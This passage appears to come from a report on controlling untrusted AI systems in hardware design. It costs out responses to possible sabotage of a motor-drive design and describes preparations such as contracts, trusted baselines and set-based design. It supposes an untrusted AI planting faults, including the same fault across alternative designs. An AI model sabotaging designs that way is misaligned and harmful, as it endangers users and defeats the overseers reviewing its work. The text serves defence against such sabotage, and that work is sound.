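| Edit the suspect items | $10,000 | $0 | 4% × F = $8,000 | 2% × S = $100,000 | $118,000 |
| Replace the power stage | $25,000 | $20,000 | 6% × F = $12,000 | 1% × S = $50,000 | $107,000 |
| Replace the whole design | $60,000 | $80,000 | 10% × F = $20,000 | 0% × S = $0 | $160,000 |

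Replacing the power stage is cheapest here, but only because we assume it halves the risk of sabotage. If the fault could just as easily be elsewhere, and replacing the power stage reduced the risk only to 1.3 percent, doing so would cost $122,000, more than editing. If both sabotage risks were two and a half times as high, editing would cost $268,000 and replacing the power stage $182,000, so replacing the whole design would be the best choice.

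Nobody has measured s, the chance that sabotage survives the edit, for an untrusted AI system, so it is more useful to calculate the value of s at which the decision changes. In this example, replacing the whole design costs less than editing it once s exceeds about 2.8 percent. The client can then consider whether its checks justify a lower figure. If a fault could injure someone, the client may prefer to set a maximum acceptable risk and compare costs only among the options that meet it.

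### Preparing to defer

Deferring takes much less work if the client has prepared for it. The simplest preparation is to fix the interfaces by writing contracts for the main modules before the untrusted AI system starts work. Trusted engineers then know what a replacement must do, and the contracts don't depend on choices hidden in the untrusted design. But modular designs often perform worse than designs whose parts share functions. For example, an AI system that has to provide a separate heat sink can't use the housing lid to cool the transistor, even if doing so might make the unit smaller and lighter. The client also has to set the contracts' limits when it knows least about the product.

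A design with deliberate margin can accept a plainer trusted part. Suppose the only trusted heat sink available has an R₁₁ of 5 K/W and leaves R₁₂ unchanged. The transistor could then give off at most 52.5/5 = 10.5 W, compared with the contract's 12 W. If all its heat came from its electrical resistance, the motor current would have to be about 6 percent lower, because this heat varies with the square of the current. If the client built in this margin from the start, every unit sold would have that limitation, even if nobody ever needed the trusted heat sink.

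A trusted baseline is a complete design, from a trusted source, that the client could build instead, such as its previous motor drive. Its components must still be on sale, and engineers must retest it whenever the requirements change. Without retesting, the client could repeat the mistake made with Ariane 5, which reused software from Ariane 4 without testing it on the new rocket's flight path.

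In the cost example, suppose a current baseline reduced the work of replacing the whole design to $15,000 and the chance of a mistake to 2 percent. The total would fall to $99,000, which is $8,000 less than replacing the power stage, but keeping the baseline current would probably cost more than $8,000. With the higher sabotage risks, the baseline would save $61,000. It is therefore most valuable to a client that has strong reasons for suspicion or faces serious harm from a fault. Reviewers can also compare the untrusted design with the baseline.

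Set-based design, an approach best known from Toyota, goes further by developing several concepts for each important module and dropping them as tests rule them out. In ordinary development, a team usually picks one concept early and keeps revising it. With set-based design, if a reviewer later flags the finned heat sink, a trusted metal block that carries heat into the housing floor may already be available. Engineers also exchange ranges instead of single values. The heat-sink team might accept heights from 23.0 to 24.0 mm and the housing team anything up to 23.6 mm, which leaves 23.0 to 23.6 mm open for both.

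Two alternatives for each of five modules make 32 possible products. Contracts reduce the routine work to ten checks, one for each alternative, but someone still has to test the chosen combination for side effects the contracts don't cover. The alternatives should also come from different sources. If the untrusted AI system designed them all, it could have planted the same fault in all of them.

The main objection to preparing spare designs in advance is that most will never be needed. Suppose a spare cooling design costs $15,000 to develop and keep ready, and would save $60,000 if the client had to replace the heat sink. The spare is worth its price only if the chance of needing it is above 25 percent, and few modules are likely to reach that level. For most of them, a written contract is enough preparation, because it costs little and lets a trusted designer start work as soon as a reviewer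 flags the part.
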